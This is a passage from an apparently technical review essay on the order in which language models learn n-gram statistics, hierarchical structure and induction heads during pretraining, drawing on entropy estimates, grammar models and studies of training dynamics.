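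| Context | Possible contexts | Average occurrences in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 0.08 |
| Three tokens | 125 trillion | 0.0000016 |

Pythia's losses on unigram and bigram text reached their lowest points between steps 64 and 256. By then the average one-token context had occurred 2,600 to 10,000 times, while most two-token contexts had never occurred.

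Scarce data can make the simpler model the better one, even when the longer context is informative. A model estimated from $N$ sequences has a loss above its conditional entropy, by roughly $0.72/N$ bits for each probability it has to estimate. In the three-token language, the unigram model has to estimate one probability for the third token, the bigram model two and the trigram model four. Their expected losses are therefore about

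$$0.881 + \frac{0.72}{N}, \qquad 0.801 + \frac{1.44}{N}, \qquad 0.756 + \frac{2.89}{N}.$$

A uniform guess is best for up to about 6 sequences, the unigram model from 6 to 9, the bigram model from 9 to 32, and the trigram model after that. The formula is crude for such small numbers, but it reproduces the full progression from uniform to trigram without a neural network.

The order of learning depends heavily on the data. If the coefficients are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the trigram model overtakes the uniform guess after about 10 sequences, long before the unigram or bigram model would. The ideal learner then goes straight from the uniform guess to the trigram model.

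Real text is also more uneven than the averages in the table suggest. A combination that makes up one in a million positions occurs about 200 times in Pythia's first hundred steps, whether it consists of two tokens or ten. The counting argument therefore favours frequent combinations, and favours short ones only because they are usually more frequent. A rare context also contributes little to the first gradients, even if the batch is large enough to measure that context's statistics perfectly, because these gradients are essentially corpus counts.

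### What each further token is worth

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated how much each preceding letter helps to predict the next one in English. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the uncertainty would be 4.76 bits per character. Knowing the letter frequencies reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing one preceding letter reduces it to 3.32, and knowing two reduces it to 3.1.

For longer contexts, Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, as recounted in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). He thought that context beyond about 100 characters added little. On these figures, the first two letters of context reduce the entropy by 0.9 bits, and the next 98 reduce it by another 1.8 to 2.5 bits, an average of only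 about 0.02 bits per letter.

Shannon's plateau now looks doubtful. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the average loss of four transformers at different context lengths. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to level off. The improvement from longer contexts doesn't have to come from high-degree interactions, because many small pieces of evidence about a text's topic can combine largely by addition.

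Scheibner and colleagues had trained one of the four models themselves, a transformer with 1.7 billion weights, so they could also track its loss during training. The loss at short context lengths quickly came close to its final value, while the loss at long ones improved much more slowly, a small but clear difference.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, fitted a formula to this decline. They write $H_n$ for the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, and find that it approaches its limit as a power of $n$:

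$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

Counting can't give $H_n$ for long contexts, so the estimates come from the losses of trained networks, which can overestimate $H_n$ but not underestimate it. As the training data grew, the losses of several architectures converged to the same curve at short lengths, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text. The exponent $\gamma$ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText-103. At 0.325, doubling the context removes a fifth of the loss that more context could still remove, and going from 10 to 11 tokens reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much as going from one to two.

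Conditional entropy never rises as the context gets longer, in any dataset, so the curve doesn't by itself explain the learning order. The order depends on how the gain from a longer context compares with the amount of data needed to learn it.

### Sentences generated by a tree of rules

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) calculated this amount for an artificial language with a hidden grammar. Each sentence starts from a single symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces that symbol with $s$ symbols of the next level, and further rules replace each of those in turn, down to the bottom level, whose symbols are the tokens. Every level has a vocabulary of $v$ symbols, and every symbol above the bottom level has $m$ equally likely rules. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same group. The learner sees only the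 tokens and has to predict the last one.

Two tokens are related through their lowest common ancestor, the lowest symbol in the tree from which both descend. The higher this ancestor stands, the more random choices separate the tokens, and the weaker their correlation. If it is $\ell$ levels up, the typical correlation is

$$C_\ell \simeq \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3\, m^{2\ell-1}}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}},$$

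where $f$ is the fraction of all possible groups that the rules allow. Because distant tokens usually have a higher common ancestor, correlations fall in steps as the distance grows.

A learner with $P$ sentences can't measure these correlations exactly. Chance produces apparent correlations of about $1/\sqrt{v^2P}$, so a real one stands out only if it is larger. Setting the two equal gives the number of sentences required for level $\ell$:

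$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}.$$

Each additional level multiplies the requirement by $m^2$. The table gives the figures for a grammar with 32 symbols per level, eight rules per symbol and two symbols per rule. Its last column gives the number of different token sequences the rules allow, each of which would have to appear at least once in an n-gram model's training data.

| Levels of rules | Tokens of context | Sentences needed to detect correlations | Sequences an n-gram model must cover |
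|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 4 | 15 | 89 million | 10¹⁵ |

Counting works as well as any other method for short contexts, but it is impractical for long ones. There, a learner has to discover the hidden symbols, which it can do using correlations. Pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the last token, so the learner can group them and treat them as interchangeable. It can then look for correlations between these groups and the last token, and repeat the process one level up.

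Transformers trained on such sentences behaved roughly as predicted. As the training set grew, their final loss fell in steps near the calculated thresholds. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context window, the loss fell only through the steps that rely on correlations within that window. But they did not prove that gradient descent finds the hidden symbols this way.

Character-level experiments on Shakespeare and Wikipedia also tested the idea. In these texts, correlations fall smoothly with distance $t$, roughly as $t^{-1.4}$ for Shakespeare. Setting this equal to the sampling noise gives a data requirement that grows as $t^{2.8}$, so doubling the context takes about seven times as much text. The losses of networks with different context windows levelled off at amounts of text that fit this rule.

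A fixed tree seems to describe real sentences well over short distances, even though they don't follow one. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built a language model that combines neighbouring tokens step by step up a tree. On TinyStories, the model came as close to the measured conditional entropy as the best transformers did, up to a length of about eight tokens. At longer lengths it fell behind deep transformers, although Das and colleagues note that poor training could be the cause.

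### Learning curves derived from real text

The 2026 study by Cagnetta and colleagues turned this argument into a prediction for ordinary language models. They measured how strongly pairs of tokens in real text correlate at each distance $n$ and found a decline of roughly $n^{-\beta}$. With $P$ tokens of training text, chance correlations have a size of about $P^{-1/2}$, so the longest usable distance is

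$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If a network predicts nearly as well as possible within this distance and can't use anything beyond it, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$. Inserting $n^*$ into the formula for the conditional entropy gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Both exponents come from the text, and nothing in the formula describes the network.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
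|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Extra text needed for twice the context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

The losses of GPT-2-style transformers fell at close to the predicted rates. A more demanding test was whether the loss curves for different context lengths would have the same shape after rescaling the amount of text by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$, as the theory predicts. On both corpora, the rescaled curves roughly coincided.

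This gives a reason for learning nearby tokens before distant ones. Arnaboldi and colleagues assumed that tokens are independent, so their step counts gave no such reason. The result is less informative about interaction degree, because the threshold depends on correlations between two tokens. It predicts when tokens at a given distance become usable, but not whether pairs are learned before triples at the same distance.

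Cagnetta and colleagues also expect the theory to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models, which learn too slowly even within the usable distance. The threshold is not an absolute limit, because convolutional networks can do better than it allows on artificial hierarchical data by applying the same weights at every position. The tests covered contexts of only up to a few tens of tokens.

These results also don't directly show the order in which a network learns. Each point on the curves is a separate network trained on a different amount of text, whereas the learning order concerns a single network over time. The two are related in a single pass through a corpus, because every step brings new text. But a network can also learn in stages from text it has already seen.

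Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to fill in masked tokens in hierarchical sequences. The transformers learned correlations of increasing range one after another, and typically needed about a thousand passes through the same sequences to perform well. They saw no new examples after the first pass, so a scarcity of examples alone doesn't explain why they learned longer-range correlations later. The data may still have set the order, because a weaker correlation also gives a weaker gradient.

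### A grammar with ambiguous rules

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such stages. Its grammar produces trees of varying shape and has three levels of rules, with eight symbols per level. Each symbol becomes either a pair, by one of two rules, or a triple, by one of 16 rules, with equal probability. Sentences have 8 to 27 tokens, and their trees can take 1,872 shapes.

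Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last token of each sentence, using new sentences at every step, and tested them on sentences built entirely from triples. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 has that shape, so the networks had to apply rules they had mostly learned from other trees.

Because the shape varies, the end of a sentence is ambiguous. If the last three tokens are a, b and c, they may form a triple, or b and c may form a pair while a belongs to whatever came before. The rules allow the same fraction $f$ of possible pairs and possible triples, here a quarter. Given a and b, about $vf = 2$ tokens would complete a triple, and about two would complete a pair with b.

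A network that knew it was dealing with a triple would have to choose between two tokens, at a loss of $\log_2(vf)$, or 1 bit. A network that can't tell has about four candidates, which would cost 2 bits if they were all different. Some tokens complete both a pair and a triple, which lowers the loss by $f$ bits. The result is

$$\log_2(vf) + (1-f),$$

or 1.75 bits. This is the loss at which the transformers first paused. Parley calls the state bigram–trigram confusion: the network knows the local statistics but not which of them applies.

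The ambiguity ends when the network also uses the three tokens before the last three. If those form an allowed triple, the last three are almost certainly a triple too, because two allowed triples in a row seldom occur by chance. The loss then falls to the level for a known triple.

To go further, the network needs rules from higher levels, which limit the symbols that can stand above the last token. If $N_{k-1}$ is the average number of candidates left when a network uses $k-1$ levels of rules, then with $k$ levels it is

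$$N_k = 1 + 7\cdot\frac{16\,N_{k-1} - 1}{511}.$$

The 1 is the correct token, and the fraction is the chance that any of the seven others also fits. Starting from $N_1 = 2$, this gives 1.42 and then 1.30 candidates. The losses in the table are the base-2 logarithms of these numbers, and they are rough because the approximations work best for larger vocabularies.

| Stage | What the network uses | Loss (bits) | Additional hidden symbol |
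|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Last two visible tokens, pair or triple unknown | 1.75 | None |
| 1b | The same tokens, known to belong to a triple | 1.00 | Parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | Two levels of rules | 0.51 | Parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | All three levels | 0.38 | Ancestor of tokens 1–9 |

The last column lists the hidden symbols the network should have computed by each stage. Parley tested this by training linear probes for each symbol at four checkpoints, from step 1,024 to step 2,097,152. Each symbol became readable at the stage that requires it. The parent of tokens 22–24 appeared before that of tokens 19–21, which explains the separate stage 1b. The probes show that the information was present when the loss fell, but not that the network used it.

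These stages depend on the data. Transformers trained only on sentences made of triples have no ambiguity to resolve, and their first plateau is at the lower trigram loss. The stages that Parley describes include no unigram or bigram plateau. When the rules produce triples, most of the information about the last token is in the two preceding tokens together, so a network gains little from learning bigrams alone.

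Training reached the final loss only when the network had enough layers. With triples only, three layers were enough, and the best prediction for each stage could be read out after the layer with the same number. With variable trees, six-layer transformers reached the final loss, but three-layer ones never did, even when they were wider and trained for about ten million steps.

### Changing the share of simple sequences

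If the data determine the order in which a network learns patterns, changing how common the simple and complex patterns are should change what it learns. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested this with in-context n-grams. They mixed simple and complex random Markov chains. In the simple chains, the next token depends on the previous one, and in the complex chains, it depends on the previous three. The best strategy is to count bigrams in context for the simple chains and 4-grams for the complex ones, and the network has to infer from each sequence which to use.

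Deora and colleagues varied the share of simple sequences from 10% to 90%. The transformers reliably learned the bigram strategy, even when simple sequences were rare. The 4-gram strategy took more steps to learn as simple sequences became more common, and when their share was large enough, the networks used something close to the bigram strategy for every sequence. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 sequences raised the share of simple sequences at which the networks could still learn 4-grams. A larger batch contains a greater number of complex sequences, so how often a high-order pattern appears affects whether a network learns it.

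But frequency isn't the whole explanation, because the networks learned bigrams from a small share of the data but had trouble learning 4-grams from a small share. The data could also explain this difference. With three possible tokens, a sequence of 300 contains each one-token context about 100 times and each three-token context only about 11 times, so the 4-gram counts are much noisier. The network's structure could explain it too, because a 4-gram circuit has to retrieve more earlier tokens. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

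Trained on the mixture, the transformers used bigrams for simple sequences even though 4-grams can describe them too. This is what an ideal statistician would do. In comparing the two kinds of chain, the logarithm of a sequence's probability under chains that look back $k$ tokens is approximately

$$\text{(best fit)} - \frac{V^k(V-1)}{2}\ln T,$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $T$ the length of the sequence. For three tokens and a length of 300, the penalty is about 17 for chains that look back one token and 154 for those that look back three. The longer context has to improve the fit by 137 to be worth using.

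However, the transformer learned its preference for simple explanations from data in which they were often right. The preference wasn't built in, since networks trained only on the complex chains kept using higher-order counts when given simple chains.

### Predictions that separate the data from the network

The clearest test is a language with a strong high-order dependency and weak low-order ones, because the two explanations then predict opposite orders of learning. A correlation of size $a$ stands out from sampling noise after about $1/a^2$ sequences. In the three-token language with coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, that is about 3 sequences for the three-token term and 100 for the two-token term. If the data alone set the order, the network would learn the three-token term first. But in the network from the previous section, where that term is a product of two weights that start at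 0.01, the two-token weight gets halfway to its final value after about three time units and the three-token term after about 15.

The two explanations also differ over how much a higher degree should slow learning when strength and frequency stay the same. Abbe and colleagues estimate that when the next token depends only on the product of three out of 2,048 random tokens, learning takes about 2,000 times as many steps as when it depends on a single token. An ideal learner has to search 1.4 billion triples instead of 2,048 single tokens, but it needs only about three times as many examples, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A modest delay would therefore support the explanation based on the data, and an enormous one would support the explanation based on how networks learn.

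Varying the batch size can also help test why networks learn longer contexts late. If the cause is too little training text, a network should reach each stage after a fixed number of tokens, so larger batches should get it there in fewer steps. If the cause is that small weights take time to grow, the number of steps matters more. The results of Deora and colleagues fit the first explanation. The OpenWebText models of Michaelov and colleagues generally needed fewer steps than Pythia despite their smaller batches, which counts against it, though the comparison was confounded.

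If the order of learning comes from the data, different architectures trained on the same text should learn in the same order. The n-gram peaks did appear in the same order in transformers, Mamba and RWKV. But all three are deep networks trained by similar methods, so they could share a bias. Shallow networks would be a more informative test, because the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts the learning curve from the statistics of the text alone, yet doesn't predict that a shallow network will follow it.

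## Where the explanations fail on real pretraining runs

The explanations predict which interactions a model learns first, but also how abruptly it learns them, how much the learning of different orders overlaps, and how long each order takes. Ordinary pretraining runs provide evidence on all of these predictions, and several fail, although defenders of the explanations usually have a reasonable reply.

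### A smooth loss made of sudden drops

If training pauses at lower-order solutions, the loss should fall in steps, as it does when small transformers learn in-context Markov chains. But in large pretraining runs, the average loss falls smoothly. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to natural language.

One reply is that a model learns many patterns, each suddenly but at a different time, so the average loss hides the individual drops. Suppose a model learns patterns one after another, and the $k$-th lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $1/k^2$. The first drop removes 61% of the loss that learning all the patterns would remove. The 11th removes about 9% of what remains at that point, the 101st about 1%, and the 1,001st about 0.1%. The loss curve would show a few steps at first and then look smooth.

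Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found good evidence for this on real text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens, each in its own context. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve,

$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{end}} + \frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\kappa(t-\tau)}},$$

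where $\Delta$ is the total fall, $\kappa$ determines how abrupt it is, and $\tau$ is the time by which half of it has happened. Most tokens stayed on a plateau, dropped within a limited period, and stayed on a lower plateau. The same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in their timing. When the researchers replaced every token's drop with one average shape, placed at that token's $\tau$, the sum closely matched the slope of the overall loss. The same method worked across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 runs with models of about 400 million to 6 billion weights. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on synthetic arithmetic with all difficulty levels equally common. The model still learned the shortest expressions first, but its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead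 of following the usual power law. The shape of the average curve therefore depends on how many tokens the model learns at each point in training.

The fit assumes one main transition per token, which isn't always true. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens, out of a million, that their models eventually predicted very well despite large rises in loss during training. For 92% of them, the loss rose suddenly at some point and later recovered.

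A sudden drop can also happen without an escape from a saddle. A directly trained weight that is used only in a rare context also reaches its final value late. Researchers often plot training against the logarithm of time, and on that axis the weight's progress looks S-shaped too. A weight that follows $1-e^{-t}$ gets from 10% to 90% of its final value while $t$ grows by a factor of 22, which is a short stretch on an axis that runs from one step to a million.

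Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that even single-token curves hide breakthroughs, because predicting one token can require several skills. Their method splits each change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions in the space of weights. To first order, the contribution of a direction $b$ between two checkpoints is

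$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance the weights moved along it. They also add a correction for curvature. On three-digit addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit in the answer. Grouping them by the separate contributions also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. But the method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

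Averaging can thus reconcile sudden learning with a smooth loss, but it can't reconcile a smooth loss with one stage per n-gram order. The bigram loss is so far below the unigram loss that if a model learned all the unigrams, paused, and then learned all the bigrams, the pause would be visible in the average loss. The transitions that average out must each involve much less than a whole order, perhaps only a single n-gram or a group of related ones.

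### Sudden drops in real runs

Some changes are large enough to show in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss drops sharply when induction heads form, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar drop when BERT learned to follow grammatical relations.

Chen and colleagues trained the 12-layer BERT-Base on books and Wikipedia. They measured syntactic attention by checking how often the best attention head for each grammatical relation linked a word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. In all three runs, this accuracy rose sharply within a brief period, and the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. During the second part of that fall, the model began to judge difficult grammatical sentences correctly. The pattern didn't depend on all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy. Learning-rate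 warm-up ended at step 10,000, so it is an unlikely cause.

The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. BERT needs this syntactic attention to master complex grammar, since models that never developed it failed to do so. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training improved the final model, but suppressing it for too long made the model worse. With syntactic attention blocked, BERT learned another strategy, which produced its own sudden drop in loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two strategies compete. Edelman and colleagues saw something similar on Markov chains, where a useful unigram solution delayed the formation of the induction head.

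These drops fit the saddle explanation better than the smooth average does, but the number of interacting tokens doesn't explain their timing. An adjective and its noun are only two words, yet BERT took 20,000 steps to link them reliably. Recognising the relation may require more context than those two words. BERT's training to predict masked tokens may also matter. The BERT that Rende and colleagues trained on TinyStories also had a long plateau followed by a quick drop, whereas the smooth curves come mostly from models that predict the next token.

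### Circuits that form without lowering the loss

Other changes inside a model are gradual and bring no visible benefit. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines a neuron that activates on German text in one of the smallest Pythia models, with 70 million weights. The neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and also switches on later neurons that complete common German trigrams.

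The model learned to predict these trigrams and to detect German at about the same time, around checkpoint 10. At first the two abilities were independent. Fixing the neuron's activity at its average for English text, which removes the information that a text is German, barely affected the trigram predictions. As training continued, the same intervention raised the loss on the trigrams more and more, eventually more than doubling it. Without the intervention, the model's trigram predictions hardly improved over the same period.

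So the model gradually connected two circuits it already had, with no obvious benefit. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection keeps the trigram neurons from responding to text in other languages. They chose trigrams that depend strongly on the German neuron, so the finding may not hold for trigrams in general.

They also found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Most of these neurons lost this ability within a few checkpoints, and most had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions even while they had it. None of the explanations predicts that a network will learn so many features it hardly uses and then drop them.

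Around the tenth checkpoint, the model learned many things at once, in English as well as German. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up contributed to this. If so, part of the apparent transition comes from the training schedule. The order in which models learn n-grams is less likely to be an artefact of the schedule, because Belrose and colleagues found that a much longer warm-up made no consistent difference to their n-gram curves.

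Defenders of sudden learning can reply that their theories concern changes that lower the loss, and that a reorganisation that doesn't change the loss may follow other rules. Quirke and colleagues don't regard their results as refuting those theories.

A model can even become simpler as it learns. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings shrinks when we require their loss to be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum:

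$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near its minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A lower value means that more weight settings do about equally well.

In a two-layer transformer trained on part of the Pile, $\lambda$ fell for about 2,000 steps while the heads that attend to the previous token were forming. Theories of saddle-to-saddle learning describe solutions of increasing complexity, so they don't cover this. Hoogland and colleagues point to a possible answer in Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after $n$ examples approximately minimises

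$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

with $L$ the average loss. Lowering $\lambda$ at constant loss also improves this quantity. But they estimated $\lambda$ at points that aren't minima, and gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so they leave the explanation open.

### Frequent phrases and rare pairs

The first gradients give no reason to expect a strict sequence in which a model learns every bigram before any trigram, because these gradients depend on how common a context is, not its length. Suppose the two-token context "one of" occurs at one in 5,000 positions and a single rare token at one in a million. If both predict their next token equally well and the network has a feature for each, the gradient for "one of" is 200 times as large.

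Real runs also suggest that the stages overlap. Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models matched the unigram model best at around step 1,000, but by then most of their continuations contained "of the first", so frequent word pairs were already affecting the output during the supposed unigram stage. The phrase doesn't prove that the models had learned the trigram, because a bigram model that prefers "the" after "of" and "first" after "the" would also produce it. The generation settings also strongly favoured the most likely token.

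The transformer trained by Hoogland and colleagues began to learn longer phrases before it had fully matched the corpus's bigram distribution. Its predictions came closest to that distribution around step 900, when their loss against it was still 0.3 nats above the minimum. After that, the model improved at common trigrams and 4-grams while its predictions moved away from the bigrams.

Wang, Yang and colleagues sorted tokens by the shortest context that gave the model 90% of its full-context performance in predicting them. The average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context, and fell as token frequency rose. The stages therefore hold as a trend in the averages, though many individual tokens could be exceptions.

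None of these studies compared individual trigrams and bigrams of equal frequency, which would show whether order matters apart from frequency. The closest evidence comes from the regressions of Chang and colleagues. After they accounted for the target token's frequency, the length of the available context and the average frequency of the words in it each explained only another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in learning time. However, the average frequency of those words doesn't measure how often the whole phrase occurs.

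In the staircase theory of Abbe and colleagues, learning one term can help a network learn only terms that contain it or share most of its inputs. "Of the" may help with "one of the", but not with a rare pair of chemical names. The theory therefore doesn't require a network to learn every low-order term before any higher-order one. Real runs rule out a single staircase for the whole language, but the theory is compatible with thousands of short staircases that a network climbs at different times.

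### Copying from far back

Induction heads are a harder case for the idea that models learn short contexts before long ones, because they can copy a token from anywhere in the input. In the transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, they came after common phrases:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the corpus bigrams |
| 900–6,500 | The model learns common trigrams and 4-grams and starts to use positions |
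| 6,500–8,500 | First-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer induction heads form |

Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to read each other's output in the second stage, before any copying was measurable. The model was therefore still learning common phrases when the induction circuit began to form.

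In larger models, induction heads also appear early. Olsson and colleagues put their formation at between 1 and 3 billion training tokens, a small part of a typical run, and later work found a range from 64 million to 2 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this spread by the training settings. For a batch of $B$ sequences with $C$ tokens each, they predict the step at which the heads start to form as

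$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 570{,}000.$$

Pythia trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. For that batch size, the formula gives about step 390, or 820 million tokens, as the point where the model starts to copy across hundreds of tokens. Pythia's predictions were moving away from unigrams and bigrams between steps 256 and 1,024, so copying starts during that period. The model can't have finished learning rarer trigrams and 5-grams by then, because it had hardly encountered many of them.

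This is possible because an induction head applies one simple copying rule to all tokens, whereas a model that stores corpus n-grams has to learn a separate association for every phrase. A name that occurs twice in a story and a variable that occurs twice in a program train the same weights. Most individual pairs of tokens are rare in the corpus, but repeated pairs are common in almost any long text. The distance between repeats makes little difference, because the second head attends by matching tokens rather than by position.

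Aoyama and colleagues confirmed that repetition matters. Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which pairs seldom repeat. The researchers also generated texts in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same successor followed it. No induction heads formed if either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

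*In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a similar order in small transformers that solve algebra problems with symbols whose meaning changes from one input to the next. The models first learned to predict punctuation such as the equals sign. At the next sharp drop in loss, they learned to copy facts verbatim from the context. Later, they learned to infer facts that weren't stated.

The early copying contradicts explanations based on context length alone, such as the argument that distant correlations require more data. But that argument was about separate corpus correlations, and arguably was never meant to cover a single rule that works for all tokens. The moment argument fits the timing better. Copying has interaction degree four, so a model should learn it after corpus bigrams, and it does.

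It is less clear whether models have to learn the corpus bigrams first. By their main measure, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads didn't form in synthetic languages where each token was independent of the one before it, even when repetition was frequent and reliable. Other measures showed partial copying in some of these cases. Bietti and colleagues, by contrast, obtained induction heads in runs that trained only on the tokens to be copied.

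### Architectures without attention

Michaelov and colleagues found that the n-gram peaks came in the same order in Mamba and RWKV as in transformers, so attention can't be the general cause. This weakens the theory of factored attention layers more than any other, because its depth rule depends on the number of attention layers, and Mamba and RWKV have none.

The explanation may still hold in a more general form. In all three architectures, the current token can influence the output without passing through the part of the network that combines it with earlier tokens. Using earlier tokens requires additional weights, and gradient descent trains these more slowly if they start small and multiply one another. Theories of saddles and first gradients rely only on this difference, so they don't require attention.

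The comparison also tested context length rather than interaction degree, so Mamba and RWKV might learn interactions among many tokens in a different order from transformers and still produce the same n-gram peaks. Attention-specific theories remain useful for circuits that only attention layers have, such as induction heads.

### Evening out the frequencies

If the data determine what a model learns first, changing the data should change the stages of learning. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as which of two countries is larger. They trained transformers with 163 million weights on natural text mixed with a small share of synthetic sentences stating correct comparisons.

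At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choice from three features: which country had appeared more often in training, which the question mentioned first, and which was larger. They measured a feature's importance by how much the predictions worsened without it. At first the models chose the more frequent country, then they favoured the country in a particular position in the question, and finally they chose the correct answer. The frequency phase peaked at around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000.

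In natural text, a few countries are very common and most are rare. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the frequency phase became much weaker when the researchers selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The conference abstract describes the phase as disappearing, but in the full paper it nearly disappeared only when the countries were equally frequent in both the natural text and the synthetic sentences.

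This shows that the data cause the phase, at least in small models, but it doesn't rule out a built-in bias towards simple statistics. If all countries are equally common, their frequencies don't favor any one of them, so even a network with a strong bias towards unigrams would show no frequency phase.

The more informative result is that the models learned to answer correctly sooner when countries appeared equally often. The frequency shortcut may have been holding them back, as unigrams did in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, or they may have benefited from more examples of countries that are normally rare. Chan and colleagues point out that selecting different text also changes its topics, so the frequencies weren't the only difference.

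The phases don't form a fixed sequence either. When synthetic sentences made up 1% of the training data, the models skipped the position phase and went straight from frequency to correct answers, so the position phase isn't a necessary step. When these sentences made up 0.01% or less, the models never got beyond position.

Similar phases appear in OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. At the first available checkpoint of the largest model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent answer is usually wrong, so the model was following frequency rather than partial knowledge of the facts. Nobody altered the training data at this scale, so the evidence about causes comes only from the small models.

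### Predicting when a stage begins

None of the theories predicts the training step at which a stage will begin in a real model. Im and colleagues' calculation stops being accurate while the model's predictions are still nearly uniform. In saddle theories, the length of a plateau depends on the size of the initial weights and the optimiser. Cagnetta and colleagues derive how fast the loss falls as the amount of text grows, but not how many tokens a model needs to reach a particular stage.

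The OLMo-2 model with 32 billion weights began to compare countries correctly after about 400 billion training tokens, and the one with 13 billion weights after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights never did. Chan and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failure to insufficient capacity, which is plausible, but no theory predicted how much capacity would be needed.

The formula for induction heads is the best available prediction. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across GPT-2 and Pythia models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. However, the formula was fitted to earlier runs rather than derived from any theory, its constant $T$ is unexplained, and it covers only one circuit.

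Even so, the formula shows that doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before induction heads form by about 23% and raises the number of tokens by about 55%. The number of steps would halve if too little text were the only reason for the delay, and would not change if the only reason were the slow growth of small weights. Both causes probably contribute, and neither is enough alone to explain the delay for induction heads.

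The size of the model had no significant effect on the timing. This counts against one prediction of Zhang and colleagues, who found that adding heads to a simplified attention layer shortens the plateaus. Larger models usually also have different initial weights and learning rates, which could cancel the effect. But a theory that needs all these settings as inputs can't yet predict the timing of a real run.

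The table compares each explanation with the evidence from real pretraining.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What real runs show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards low-order statistics | Models use low orders before high ones | The order holds on average up to 5-grams, but stages overlap, and tests of interaction degree are few | Good description of the average; no strict sequence |
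| Content of the first gradients | Frequent combinations come first, whatever their length | Token frequency largely determines when a model learns a token; no direct comparison of equally frequent bigrams and trigrams | Well supported for the earliest steps; silent about later ones |
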